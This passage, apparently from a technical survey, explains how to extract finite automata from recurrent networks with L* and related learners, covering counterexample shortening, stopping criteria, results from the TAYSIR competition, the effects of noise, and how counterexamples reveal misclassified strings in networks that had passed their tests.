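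### Making counterexamples shorter

When a test finds several counterexamples, the easiest policy is to return the shortest, as partition refinement does. A sampler can start with short strings and allow longer ones only when the short ones stop producing counterexamples. An experimenter can also shorten a counterexample after finding it, using two methods that work with any equivalence test.

The first is to cut the string at the earliest point where the network and the hypothesis disagree. With a recurrent acceptor, this needs only one run. The 57-token string begins with `{c{}{(b[]){()}c}[]()}`, which is balanced and has 21 tokens. The first hypotheses did not allow nesting, so if the network accepts this prefix, the prefix is a counterexample by itself and the other 36 tokens are unnecessary.

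The second is to delete symbols one at a time, keeping each deletion if the shorter string is still a counterexample. In the comparison on balanced brackets, random sampling found `(()i)ma` for the GRU. If the network treats letters as neutral, one pass of seven trials removes the three letters and leaves `(())`, the string that refinement had found. A pass over a 57-token string takes 57 trials, far fewer than the 523 cells per column.

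Shortening a counterexample by deleting symbols can replace one disagreement between the network and the hypothesis with another. If the original string exposed a rare error by the network, the shortened one may expose only a mistake in the unfinished hypothesis. The experimenter should therefore store the original and test it again on later hypotheses. The learner may also discover fewer states from a shorter string and so need more equivalence queries.

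A hard limit on length is riskier because some errors have no short counterexample, as with the network that accepts only strings of fewer than 20 a's. If two DFAs with $n$ and $k$ states accept different languages, they differ on some string of at most $n + k - 2$ symbols. For that network and the one-state hypothesis, this bound is $21 + 1 - 2 = 20$, which is also the length of the shortest counterexample. The number of states $n$ in the network's DFA isn't known in advance, so a limit should rise as the hypotheses grow.

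### Which learner to use

L\* and the tree-based Kearns–Vazirani learner reach the same automaton if the teacher finds every counterexample, but Kearns–Vazirani can need many more counterexamples. Muškardin compares L\* to a breadth-first exploration and Kearns–Vazirani to a depth-first one. On a DFA with 1,000 states, L\* might finish in three rounds, since repairing the table uncovers many states without further counterexamples. Kearns–Vazirani mostly finds one state per counterexample and would need about 999 rounds. However, it usually makes fewer membership queries, and Muškardin recommends it for general use, with L\* as the safer choice when testing is limited.

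The difference also affects a sampling test, because Angluin's sample sizes grow with each equivalence query. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the teacher must draw 669 strings to accept a hypothesis at the third query but 69,706 at the 999th. Rechecking old counterexamples before each equivalence query makes some of these queries unnecessary.

The tree learner's small steps help when the extraction may never finish. L\* can spend minutes filling its table, as it did with the 57-token string, and until it finishes the experimenter has only the previous hypothesis. The tree learner produces a slightly larger automaton after each counterexample, so there is nearly always a recent one to return. Muškardin and colleagues relied on this in the 2023 competition for three networks whose behaviour was not regular. They stopped the learner after 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds, and the automata had error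 rates of 0.007%, 0.014% and 0.007%.

For a small language and short counterexamples, Angluin's original version is good enough, and it is the easiest to check by hand. For anything larger, there is little reason to keep adding all prefixes. TTT is a sensible default when counterexamples come from random sampling, since these tend to be long and contain many irrelevant symbols. L# is attractive if each query takes a lot of computation, as with a bidirectional transformer, and the tree still fits in memory. The recommendations for TTT and L# rest on the bounds and on experiments with software, because published extractions from networks have mostly used L\* and Kearns–Vazirani.

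## When the procedure stops and what to do when it does not

Extraction runs two nested loops. The inner loop updates the observation table until L\* can build a hypothesis from it. The outer loop submits the hypothesis to the teacher and runs the inner loop again if the teacher returns a counterexample. The inner loop always ends, whatever language the network accepts, but the outer loop ends only when no counterexamples remain or the teacher fails to find one.

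### Why the table always settles

Let $d$, the number of duplicates in the table, be the number of strings in $S$ minus the number of different rows among them. In the run on the strings without 000, the first counterexample left $S$ with four strings but two different rows, so $d$ was 2.

A consistency repair adds a column and leaves $S$ unchanged. The new column separates at least two strings that had the same row, so $d$ falls by at least 1. A closedness repair adds a string to $S$ whose row no other string in $S$ has, so the number of strings and the number of different rows both rise by 1 and $d$ stays the same. L\* can therefore make at most $d$ consistency repairs before its next hypothesis, and in the 000 run it made two.

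The closedness repairs in between run out too, because $c$ suffixes allow at most $2^c$ different rows, whether or not the language is regular.

The inner loop can still take a very long time. If a 57-symbol counterexample refutes a one-state hypothesis, $S$ may hold 58 strings with 56 duplicates. That allows up to 57 columns, and therefore up to $2^{57}$ rows, or about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$. Real runs stay far below this bound, but the bound explains how L\* could spend nearly all of a 400-second run on a single 57-token counterexample from the bracket language model.

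### Why the counterexamples may never run out

A non-regular language has infinitely many Myhill–Nerode classes, by the theorem that Marzouk states, so every hypothesis is wrong. It is even wrong on infinitely many strings. If a DFA and the network disagreed on only finitely many, one could build those exceptions into a larger DFA, and the language would be regular after all. An exact teacher would therefore always have another counterexample to give. (Finite-precision arithmetic changes this only in principle.)

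With an approximate teacher, the outer loop can end even if the language is not regular. Suppose the teacher tests only binary strings of up to ten symbols, of which there are 2,047. L\* keeps every counterexample in its table, and each new hypothesis agrees with the table, so no string can be a counterexample twice. The run must therefore end after at most 2,047 counterexamples. The final automaton agrees with the network on every string the teacher tests, but the fact that the run ended is not evidence that they agree on any others.

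### Counting a's and b's

The language $a^n b^n$, some number of a's followed by equally many b's, is a simple example of a case where the procedure never stops. Appending $b^i$ to $a^i$ gives a string in the language, but appending it to a longer run of a's does not, so every number of a's forms its own class. A DFA that is correct up to a given $n$ needs $2n+2$ states, two more each time $n$ increases by one. It uses $n+1$ states to count the a's, $n$ to count the b's still missing, and one as a dead state.

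Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM language model on 5,000 such strings with an average length of 50, or about 25 a's. Their extraction reached $n = 20$ before the 400 seconds ran out. The network may well count further, since it was trained on longer strings.

Reaching $n = 40$ would take an estimated hour and a half, or slightly less. This assumes that the last three completed hypotheses, which took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build, were the automata for $n = 18$, 19 and 20. If so, the times grow almost exactly as $n^3$, since scaling down from 63 seconds predicts 54.0 for $n = 19$ and 45.9 for $n = 18$. Adding up the same curve from $n = 1$ to $n = 20$ gives 347 seconds, and the unfinished hypothesis had used another 53, for a total of 400. The search for counterexamples also took some time, so the fit can't really be this good.

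The cubic growth seems to come from the table. With all prefixes included, $S$ has about $n^2/2$ strings, and L\* needs at least $n$ suffixes to tell the states apart. One more level adds about $n$ strings and at least one suffix, so it adds on the order of $n^2$ cells, and each cell is a string whose length also grows with $n$. A learner that keeps one access string per state has only about $2n$ strings in $S$, so its work per level would grow as $n^2$. It would get further in the same time but would not finish either.

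### Six difficult networks from a competition

*TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a spring 2023 contest that asked teams to replace trained networks with simpler models, without seeing the networks' training data. The first track had eleven networks that accept or reject strings. Teams received each network with its validation strings, and the organisers measured how often a submitted model disagreed with the network on other strings. Half of the score depended on this error and the rest on memory and computing time.

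Five of the networks gave little trouble. The table shows two teams' results on the other six. Muškardin and colleagues won the competition. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) used L\* with random sampling, as reported in *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*. The third column gives each network's accuracy on its own task. The errors are disagreements with the network.

| Dataset | Training data | Network's accuracy | Winners | Neural-Checker |
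|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a regular language | 99.8% | 7,708 states; 7.5% error | 38,400 states; 8.4% |
| 6 | a regular language | 99.7% | 18 states; 0.002% | 2 states; 0.001% |
| 8 | proteins: enzyme or not | 73.0% | 32.7% | 1 state; 32.7% |
| 9 | a context-free language | 63.9% | 200 rounds; 0.75% | 33,700 states; 3.1% |
| 10 | the same language | 64.7% | 1,500 rounds; 1.5% | 18,300 states; 5.2% |
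| 11 | proteins: enzyme or not | 59.8% | 500 rounds; 0.84% | 16,000 states; 2.2% |

(Context-free languages allow nested structure, such as balanced brackets.) The winners' report gives its error rates as percentages, such as 0.075% for dataset 1, but the organisers' results show that these numbers are fractions, so the correct rate is 7.5%. The rates of 0.007%, 0.014% and 0.007% quoted in the previous section for datasets 9 to 11 are also a hundred times too low. The table has the corrected figures.

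A long run can fit the automaton to the strings used to test it, as happened on Dataset 1. A 200-state automaton had a reported error of "0.12%", presumably 12%, and one with 7,708 states reduced this to 7.5%. The larger automaton agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation strings. But Muškardin and colleagues had used these strings as test cases in their equivalence queries, so L\* had added states until the automaton classified all of them as the network did. Agreement on them was therefore guaranteed and did not show how well the automaton matched the network on other strings. Anyone who includes a set of strings in the equivalence test needs a second set, which the teacher never uses, to judge the result.

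On dataset 6 both teams stopped early with almost no error on the organisers' test strings. Neural-Checker's sampling test accepted the first hypothesis, which had two states. The winners' 18-state automaton did slightly worse. A stronger equivalence test found many counterexamples to the 18-state automaton, and the hypotheses then grew substantially. An exact automaton for the network's language therefore needs more than 18 states. Both submitted automata misclassify some strings, but the test set contained hardly any of them.

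On dataset 8, the winners found no meaningful structure, and stopping the learner at various points did not improve accuracy. For Mayr and colleagues, longer runs made the automaton larger and less accurate. Their best submission was a model that rejects every string. The winners' entry beat it by 0.02 percentage points, a difference of one string if the test set was about as large as the validation set.

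The network for dataset 11 had learned the same protein task even less well, yet a DFA imitates it with an error below 1%. So a network's accuracy on its task is a poor guide to how well a DFA will fit it. (Datasets 9 and 10 look easier than they are, because giving every string the same answer would apparently already bring the error down to about 7%.)

The last three rows also show that time spent in one loop leaves less for the other. Neural-Checker's runs on these networks lasted between 18 and 21 hours. On dataset 10, L\* made one equivalence query and about three million membership queries, so nearly all the work went into repairing one table. The winners used Kearns–Vazirani, so 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds should have given automata with about as many states. These automata were a small fraction of the size of Neural-Checker's and made between a quarter and two fifths as many errors.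 This is likely because each of their states was added to fix a disagreement on an actual test string, whereas an L\* table also adds states that few test strings reach. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the winners tested on the validation strings themselves, while Mayr and colleagues copied only the lengths of those strings.

(Neural-Checker's results list no equivalence queries at all for dataset 11, next to 16,000 states. L\* can't do this when it starts from the empty string alone, since a table without duplicates needs no consistency repair and yields a first hypothesis with at most two states. Perhaps the count covers only the time since the last restart.)

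### Which noise L\* smooths out

One might hope that L\* would ignore a few odd answers and return the simple automaton underneath. Ye and colleagues tested this with teachers made from a known DFA plus a controlled amount of noise. They generated random DFAs with roughly 20 to 60 states and 3 to 20 letters, and drew test strings with an average length of 99. The learner was Kearns–Vazirani, with a sampling test at $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.005$ and a limit of 250 rounds. They compared three kinds of noise over a range of strengths:

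- Output noise, the kind in their comparison of string lengths, reverses a small random share of the answers. A repeated question gets the same answer.
- Input noise replaces each letter of the string with a small probability before the DFA reads it.
- Counter noise adds up a fixed number for each letter and also accepts every string whose total is zero or less.

The table gives the average share of strings on which the noisy teacher, and then the learned automaton, differs from the original DFA.

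| Noise | Noisy teacher | Learned automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1% | 12.6% |
| Output | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Output | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| Output | 0.15% | 0.027% |
| Output | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Input | 0.92% | 5.4% |
| Input | 0.38% | 1.3% |
| Input | 0.12% | 0.030% |
| Input | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| Counter | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Counter | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| Counter | 0.025% | 0.035% |

Random noise has a sharp threshold, at about 0.25% for output noise and somewhere between 0.1% and 0.5% for input noise. Below the threshold, the learned automaton is closer to the original DFA than its noisy teacher is, but above it the automaton is much further from the original than the teacher is. At 1% output noise, the automaton describes neither the original DFA nor the noisy teacher, differing from the original on 12.6% of strings and from the teacher on 13.3%.

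With counter noise there is no threshold, because the learned automaton is further from the original than the teacher is, however weak the noise. At most noise strengths, the learned automaton is also closer to the teacher than to the original. The counter is part of the teacher's language, and the learner treats it that way.

In a fourth experiment, an intermediate case, the original DFA rejected every string that began with a certain forbidden sequence, and the noisy teacher accepted each of these strings with probability 1/2. The result was 1.2 to 1.3 times closer to the original DFA than to one that accepts all these strings.

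Even weak noise keeps the outer loop going. Suppose the learner proposes the correct 40-state DFA at the 40th equivalence query. With these settings, the teacher draws 6,605 strings. At 0.1% output noise, six or seven of them will have reversed answers on average, and the chance that none does is about one in 700. So the teacher almost always refutes the correct automaton, and the learner keeps adding states for individual reversed answers. Ye and colleagues report that most runs reached the round limit. The extra states did little harm at this noise level, presumably because very few strings lead to them.

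They also offer a theoretical reason for the difference. Output noise almost surely produces a language that no computer program can list, whereas a counter is a simple program. To equal the noisy language, a given language must match the coin flips on every string, and the probability that it matches them on the first $k$ strings shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. There are only countably many programs, so the probability that any of their languages matches is also zero.

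A trained network is also a program, so its mistakes are never random in this strict sense. They may still look random to a learner, and Ye and colleagues leave experiments on recurrent networks to future work. But some recurrent designs can count, and a network computes its mistakes with the same weights as its correct answers, so the counter seems the better comparison. The experience of Weiss and colleagues is consistent with this. Whenever a network had failed to learn its language properly, their procedure soon found misclassified strings and began to build very large DFAs. They note that this result isn't necessarily incorrect, since the complexity comes from the network.

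### Choosing a limit and an automaton to return

Weiss and colleagues limit either the running time or the size of the automaton, because some networks would otherwise yield DFAs with more than 30,000 states. A time limit is easy to set, but it usually interrupts L\* in the middle of a repair, and the result depends on the computer's speed. Muškardin recommends limiting the number of rounds or states, which makes a run repeatable. Another option is to limit query length, as in the sampling experiments.

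The experimenter can also limit the equivalence test so that the run ends. Muškardin suggests restricting it to part of the input space, such as strings covered by a safety property that someone wants to verify, or brackets up to a fixed depth. If the test uses only a finite set of strings, the outer loop must end, for the reason given above.

Ye and colleagues chose their limit of 250 rounds by experiment. They paused some trial runs every 20 rounds to measure the distance to the original DFA, and found that it had mostly levelled off by round 250. A real network has no original DFA to compare with, but one can plot the extracted automaton's agreement with the network on held-out strings in the same way.

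When a run hit its limit, Mayr and colleagues built a "partial model" from the unfinished table instead of returning the last hypothesis, so that they could use the answers collected since then. This makes sense after 18 hours inside one inner loop, as the last hypothesis may have only a state or two. But an unfinished table doesn't determine every transition, so the program has to pick some of the target states itself.

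Returning an earlier hypothesis may be better than returning the last one. Ye and colleagues saved the automaton every ten rounds and, at the end, returned the smallest saved one that was almost equivalent to the last. They counted two automata as almost equivalent if the total probability of the strings on which they disagreed was at most a thousandth of the total probability of the strings the last one accepted. At 0.1% output noise, this cut the average size from 67 states to 45, and the result was as close to the original DFA as before. At 0.25% noise, the size fell from 95 to 68. At 1%, it stayed at about 183 because the automata were still changing when the run ended. If the size doesn't fall, that therefore suggests that the last hypothesis hasn't settled. Looser thresholds gave smaller but considerably less accurate automata.

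### Twenty times as much time

Weiss and colleagues measured how a longer run affects extraction when a network has learned its language badly. They generated ten random DFAs with ten states and ten letters, and trained two LSTMs and two GRUs on each, with hidden sizes of 50 and 100. The networks were undertrained, with average accuracies between 74% and 79%. They then extracted an automaton from each of the 40 networks five times from scratch, with time limits of 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 seconds. The table compares the shortest and longest limits. Agreement is measured between each automaton and its network, on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

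| Network, hidden size | Last hypothesis, 50 s | Last hypothesis, 1,000 s | Partition automaton, 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 116 states; 85% | 810 states; 90% | 162 states; 66% |
| LSTM, 100 | 113; 77% | 728; 82% | 309; 62% |
| GRU, 50 | 132; 86% | 830; 89% | 353; 70% |
| GRU, 100 | 141; 76% | 780; 82% | 517; 62% |

Running the extraction twenty times as long made the automata five to seven times larger and raised agreement by three to six percentage points, or roughly one point per doubling. The number of counterexamples also grew little, rising from 5.9 to 9.1 on average for the smaller LSTMs. L\* spent most of the time rebuilding its hypotheses. Even in the 50-second runs, the longest single rebuild took more than 10 seconds.

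The last column supports returning the L\* hypothesis rather than the partition automaton, which also gained almost nothing from the extra time. Weiss and colleagues suggest two explanations. Their program gives counterexamples priority over refinements, so L\* gets most of the benefit from each conflict. L\* also checks every prefix against a growing list of suffixes, while the partition automaton checks only one step ahead.

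The last hypothesis is not always useful. On the LSTM trained on email addresses, L\* proposed a 134-state automaton after 178 seconds. The teacher refuted it within five seconds, and L\* did not finish the rebuild in the remaining 218 seconds. The proposed automaton did hardly better than chance on the training strings.

### What the growth of the hypotheses indicates

If a run hasn't ended, the network's language may be regular but large, it may not be regular, or the network may have learned its task badly. These can overlap, and no finite run can decide between the first two, since any finite set of answers fits both some DFA and countless non-regular languages. But the hypotheses tend to grow in different ways. The figures here are from the extractions by Weiss and colleagues:

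| Run | New states per counterexample |
|---|---|
| Language model for $a^n b^n$ | 2, if each counterexample adds one level |
| Bracket language model, first 23 counterexamples | about 1 |
| The same model, 24th counterexample | 21 |
| Poorly trained networks, between 50 and 1,000 s | 205 to 256 |

Small, steady steps suggest a non-regular language that the network has learned well. The counterexamples then form a series, so the experimenter can test later members directly. For $a^n b^n$, the experimenter can query the network on every string of $j$ a's followed by $i$ b's with $0 \le i \le j \le 100$, which is 5,151 strings. If the network accepts exactly those with $i = j$, then the suffix $b^i$ distinguishes $i$ a's from every longer run, and any DFA that matches the network must have at least 101 states. This takes far fewer queries than running L\* until its hypothesis reaches that size.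 If the pattern breaks at 60 a's, for example, the network stops counting correctly there.

A sudden large jump in the number of states usually means that L\* has reached behaviour that follows no simple rule. In one run on the bracket model, the first 24 hypotheses grew by about a state at a time, each in under ten seconds, and added one kind of nesting after another. The next counterexample, `[([])]`, was an ordinary balanced string, but the automaton went from 26 states to 47 and took 68 seconds to build, because L\* had come across irregularities in the network. Muškardin saw similar jumps with the network for the third Tomita grammar, where the hypotheses in one run went from 5 states to 60 and then to 350.

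A large regular language can also cause big jumps, since L\* may discover hundreds of genuine states while repairing one table. In that case, though, agreement on held-out strings should eventually climb to 100%, and the teacher should stop finding counterexamples, even with ten times the search budget. For the poorly trained networks, agreement rose by only about one percentage point per doubling of the time. Kearns–Vazirani never makes big jumps, so agreement is the only curve worth watching when using it.

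Even experts can misread a growing automaton. Muškardin and colleagues saw the one for dataset 1 reach 7,708 states and suspected a context-free language, but the organisers had trained that network on a regular one. The network may have learned it in an irregular way, despite its 99.8% accuracy. It is also bidirectional, so it reads each string from both ends, and a rule that is simple from right to left can need a huge DFA from left to right. For strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1, a DFA needs 32 states reading forwards but only 7 reading backwards. Reading direction can't be the whole explanation, because the networks for datasets 2, 4 and 6 are also bidirectional and gave small automata. A simple check would be to reverse every string before passing it to the network, run L\* again, and see whether the hypotheses stay smaller.

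## Errors found in networks that had passed their tests

An automaton that keeps growing suggests that something is wrong with the network, but not where. Counterexamples are more informative because each is a specific string, and anyone can check whether the network classified it correctly. Weiss and colleagues used them to find misclassified strings, often within seconds, in several networks that had classified every training and test string correctly.

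### Judging a counterexample

When the hypothesis and the network classify a string differently, exactly one of them is correct, since the string is either in the intended language or not. If the network is correct, L\* needed more answers to refine the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis is correct, the network has misclassified the string.

| Hypothesis | Network | Intended language | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
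| accepts | rejects | rejects | hypothesis wrong |
| rejects | accepts | accepts | hypothesis wrong |
| rejects | accepts | rejects | network wrong |
| accepts | rejects | accepts | network wrong |
| same as network | same as hypothesis | the opposite | both wrong, and not a counterexample |

L\* receives the counterexample in either case, and the experimenter just keeps a separate list of the misclassified strings.

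An equivalence test returns only strings that the hypothesis and the network classify differently, so it never returns a string from the last row, where both make the same mistake. Finding those strings requires comparing the hypothesis directly with the intended language.

### An email checker that accepted 25.net

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses ending in .com, .net or .co. plus two letters. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. They supplied the valid address 0@m.com to get the extraction started, and partition refinement then found seven counterexamples:

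| String | Search time | Hypothesis | Network | Intended language | Which is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `@@y.net` | 2.93 s | accepts | rejects | rejects | hypothesis |
| `25.net` | 1.60 s | rejects | accepts | rejects | network |
| `5x.nem` | 2.34 s | rejects | accepts | rejects | network |
| `0ch.nom` | 8.01 s | accepts | rejects | rejects | hypothesis |
| `9s.not` | 3.29 s | accepts | rejects | rejects | hypothesis |
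| `2hs.net` | 3.56 s | rejects | accepts | rejects | network |
| `@cp.net` | 4.43 s | accepts | rejects | rejects | hypothesis |

All three strings that the network wrongly accepts lack an @, and 5x.nem does not even have a valid ending. (The published pattern requires an address to begin with a letter, which would rule out 0@m.com. The verdicts in the table are the same with or without that requirement.)

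The extraction never produced an automaton that described the network well, but these errors are certain because running the network once on 25.net confirms the mistake. Clustering the hidden states with k-means did not help, because even with up to 100 clusters it gave an automaton that rejects every string.

### A correct hypothesis and its refutation

The clearest case is an LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on a counting language and describe in the first version of the paper. A valid string contains one or more 1s, then one or more 2s, and so on up to 5, with lowercase letters allowed anywhere. This network also classified all of its 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed exactly the intended automaton. The teacher searched for another 85 seconds and found that the network accepts aca11, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

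No judgement is necessary in a case like this. When the hypothesis is the intended language, every counterexample to it is a misclassified string.

Later counterexamples are harder to interpret. L\* had by then found that the network wrongly accepts aca11 and blw11, and its next hypothesis also accepted dnm11, which the network correctly rejects. The hypothesis was wrong only because L\* had overgeneralised from the network's mistake. After 400 seconds the automaton had 118 states, whereas the intended one has seven, including the dead state.

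The same version of the paper includes a GRU trained on simple lists such as `[S,N,T]`, with an alphabet of eight symbols and no nesting. It too classified all 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Its mistakes include accepting `[0,F`, which has no closing bracket, and `[S,,`. The automaton had 441 states when the extraction ran out of time.

The share of counterexamples that expose a network error varies widely. The table leaves out the strings that Weiss and colleagues supplied themselves. Its last two rows are for the bracket networks described below.

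| Network | Counterexamples found | Network wrong | Hypothesis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email LSTM | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Counting LSTM | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| List GRU | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| GRU for one kind of bracket | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| GRU language model for three kinds of bracket | 32 | 1 | 31 |

So most counterexamples aren't evidence of a fault in the network. These proportions aren't error rates either, because the search looks for strings on which the network disagrees with the current hypothesis and doesn't take a representative sample.

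### Two bracket networks

The GRU trained to recognize balanced brackets mixed with the letters a–z classified all its training strings correctly. During extraction, the first eight counterexamples came from errors in the hypothesis automaton. The ninth, which took 10.7 seconds to find, revealed an error in the network. The network accepted an unbalanced string of deeply nested brackets with a letter v in the middle, which the hypothesis correctly rejected. The next automaton only vaguely resembled a bracket checker. Weiss and colleagues think the network had overfitted to the few very deeply nested strings in its training data.

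The earlier hypotheses had been correct to increasing depths, so the break in the pattern was easy to see even though the language isn't regular.

With three kinds of bracket, Weiss and colleagues found the first fault less directly. After the balanced counterexample `[([])]` increased the language model's automaton from 26 states to 47, they examined the new states. One of the shortest strings leading to a new accepting state was `[([a]])`, in which the brackets cross. They ran the network on this string, and the network accepted it. The automaton first goes wrong at the letter a, which should leave the state unchanged but leads to a different one.

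Only later did a counterexample itself expose an error, when the search returned `(([[])]]`. (The paper calls this the 30th counterexample, but it is the 31st in the printed list.)

Anyone can check an automaton this way by finding a shortest string that leads to each new accepting state, judging the string by hand, and then running the network on it. Running the network is essential because the automaton may disagree with it on strings that L\* never queried. In this example the jump added 21 states, so there were at most a couple of dozen strings to check.

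It also makes sense to check a language model's probabilities before calling a string a fault. Weiss and colleagues set the threshold for this model at 0.01, so the acceptor accepts a wrong bracket even if the model assigns it a probability of only 1%. They do not report the probabilities for `[([a]])`, so the fault might disappear at a slightly higher threshold.

### Why the test sets missed these strings

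A perfect score on 2,000 test strings does not rule out errors. If a network misclassified 0.15% of strings from the test distribution, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 2,000 right. This calculation applies only to strings drawn the same way as the test set.

For the email, counting and list networks, the test strings came from the same distribution as the training strings. Half were valid, and the invalid ones included random strings and altered versions of valid ones. A network can learn to reject these kinds of invalid string without learning the rule, and it can still score well because the test set contains the same kinds.

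The email data may also have contained very few .net addresses. Weiss and colleagues give an example of a generator that chooses uniformly among .com, .net and all endings of the form .co.XY. If this means that each of the 678 endings was equally likely, only about 30 of the 20,000 valid training addresses ended in .net, as did one or two of the 1,000 valid test addresses. Altered versions of .net addresses would have been just as scarce. Two of the three errors end in .net, and the third ends in .nem. This explanation is a guess, because the description could also mean that the three types of ending were equally common. The description also gives each part of the address at least two symbols, which doesn't fit 0@m.com.

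Weiss and colleagues also screened their networks on uniformly random strings, up to 1,000 for each of the lengths 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28. They kept only networks with at least 99.9% accuracy, which still allows about nine errors, and most of the strings were too easy to expose any. The alphabet has 28 symbols, so a random string of length 28 contains two brackets on average, while a balanced string nested eight deep needs at least 16.

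The three-bracket language model was evaluated by its average loss, which was about 1.7 on both the training and held-out strings. This kind of error barely changes the loss. The held-out strings were all valid, so a model that puts 1% of its probability on a wrong bracket adds only about 0.01 to the loss at that position.

Some of these errors would have been easy to find without L\*. The list network's alphabet gives only 4,681 strings of up to four symbols, and running the network on all of them would have revealed the errors on `[[,]`, `[S,,` and `[0,F`. Checking every short string takes little computation when the alphabet is small, and is worth doing first. It becomes impractical for the email network at the length of 25.net, because that network's alphabet gives more than three billion strings of six symbols.

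### A wrong rule with the right number of states

An extracted automaton can explain a bad test score. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on the fifth Tomita grammar, the language of binary strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Both networks failed their tests, with an accuracy of 0.83, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.67. The automaton extracted from each network agreed with it on every test string, so Wickramasinghe and colleagues conclude that the networks themselves had failed to learn the language.

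They do not say which rule the networks had learned instead, but some arithmetic suggests one. Suppose a network accepts every string of even length. There are 65,534 non-empty binary strings of up to 15 symbols, and 21,844 of them have even length. Exactly half of those, 10,922, belong to the intended language, because if the length is even, an even number of 0s guarantees an even number of 1s. The network would therefore accept every valid string and an equal number of invalid ones:

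| Measure | Accepting every even-length string | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54,612 / 65,534 = 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Precision | 10,922 / 21,844 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The match isn't proof, and the number of states doesn't fit. A DFA for the even-length strings needs only two states, but both extracted automata have four. L\* never builds more states than the network's language requires, so each network must depart from the even-length rule on at least one string. There could be very few exceptions, since a single one, rejecting the empty string, would raise the number of states to three. Checking the transitions of each extracted automaton would show what the exceptions are.

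The intended DFA also has four states, so someone who looked only at the number of states would have concluded that the networks had learned the language. Accuracy alone is no more helpful, because a network that rejects everything would also score 0.83.

### When there is no exact statement of the intended language

A counterexample can be judged even if the intended language is not regular. For instance, a short program can check whether brackets balance. Often nobody can state the rule completely, which may be why someone trained a network. The simplest remedy then is to read the counterexamples. Partition refinement tends to return short ones, and a reader can see without a formal definition that 25.net is not an email address.

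A partial rule can also be enough to reveal errors. All three errors of the email network violate the rule that a valid address contains exactly one @, even though this rule doesn't specify how an address must end. Khmelnitsky and colleagues developed a verification method that uses a given property to guide the extraction.

The method compares each hypothesis with a DFA for the property before it looks for differences between the hypothesis and the network. If the hypothesis accepts a string that the property forbids, the program runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the program has found a mistake that an equivalence test cannot return, because the hypothesis and the network agree on the string. If the network rejects it, the program returns the string to L\* as a counterexample. When the hypothesis satisfies the property, the program samples random strings to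 look for any that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects.

In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks*, Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on 30 networks trained on random DFAs of up to 30 states, each with a training accuracy above 95%. They wrote 138 properties by turning some of the rejecting states of these DFAs into accepting ones, so each property allowed everything in the intended language and more. They compared their method with two simpler ones:

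| Method | Properties found violated | Average length of the string | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, without an automaton | 122 | 111 | 92 s |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 7 | 444 s |
| Check every hypothesis during extraction | 109 | 11 | 21 s |

Random sampling found the most violations, so L\* isn't needed to show that a network is faulty, but the strings it finds are ten times shorter and much easier to understand. Checking the automaton only once it was finished was clearly the worst choice. In a separate comparison on the same benchmarks, sampling strings from the current hypothesis exposed 109 violations in an average of 38 seconds, while sampling them from a fixed distribution exposed 94 in 89 seconds.

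They also trained seven networks to recognise possible chains of contact between people, using records of who met whom in places such as a hospital and a school. The networks had an average test accuracy of 99%. The property to be checked was that each person in a chain had met the next one at some time. Checking the hypotheses exposed a violation in every network, in 0.41 seconds on average. Each violation was a string of two people, found with a two-state automaton. However, these strings were shorter than any of the valid training chains, which had between 5 and 15 people.

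*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a learner that builds an automaton for the strings that the network accepts but a requirement forbids. If the automaton accepts any string, the network certainly violates the requirement, and the learner also returns real examples. If the automaton accepts nothing, the result is only an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

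### Whether rare errors matter

One can object that a search designed to find disagreements will always find something odd, and that nobody will send the network a string like `[S,,`. If the network's inputs resemble the test set, an error rate below 0.15% may be acceptable. A bracket checker that fails only at a nesting depth of nine is good enough for most purposes. The 118-state automaton for the counting language partly supports this view. It agreed with the network on every training string, and the intended automaton must have done so too, so the extra 111 states made no difference on those strings.

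The objection is weaker for 25.net, which someone might type after forgetting half of an address. It fails if an adversary can choose the input, because how often a string appears in the test data is then irrelevant.

A single error may also be one of many related errors. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found a network that wrongly accepted abcee, and the extracted automaton had a loop that reads abce. They repeated the loop from 1 to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings. They then automated this check, and counted an error as a "faulty flow" if the network misclassified more than 20 of the 100 strings made by repeating a loop. Of the 109 errors, 81 were faulty flows. Some of these networks had not learned their training data perfectly, so the proportion may be lower for better networks.

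The best response to an error is therefore to measure how far it extends. For aca11, the natural family to test is the 17,576 strings made of three letters followed by 11. Six of them appear among the counterexamples, and the network accepts three of those six. Running the network on the whole family would give the exact proportion it accepts and might show which letters matter.

An error family could also supply new training strings. Neither Weiss and colleagues nor Wickramasinghe and colleagues report retraining a network on the strings they found, so it is unclear how well this would work. Adding 25.net alone might only teach the network to reject that string. It would be better to add a sample from the whole family, keep the rest for testing, and run the extraction again, since the retrained network may have new faults elsewhere.

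Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores, but don't say how many networks they examined or how many were faulty. They cite a similar result outside formal languages, where Gorman and Sproat trained an LSTM-based network in 2016 to convert written numbers, using 22 million examples. It made no errors on a development set of 2.2 million examples but made occasional errors on a separate test set of 240,000.

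### When the search finds nothing

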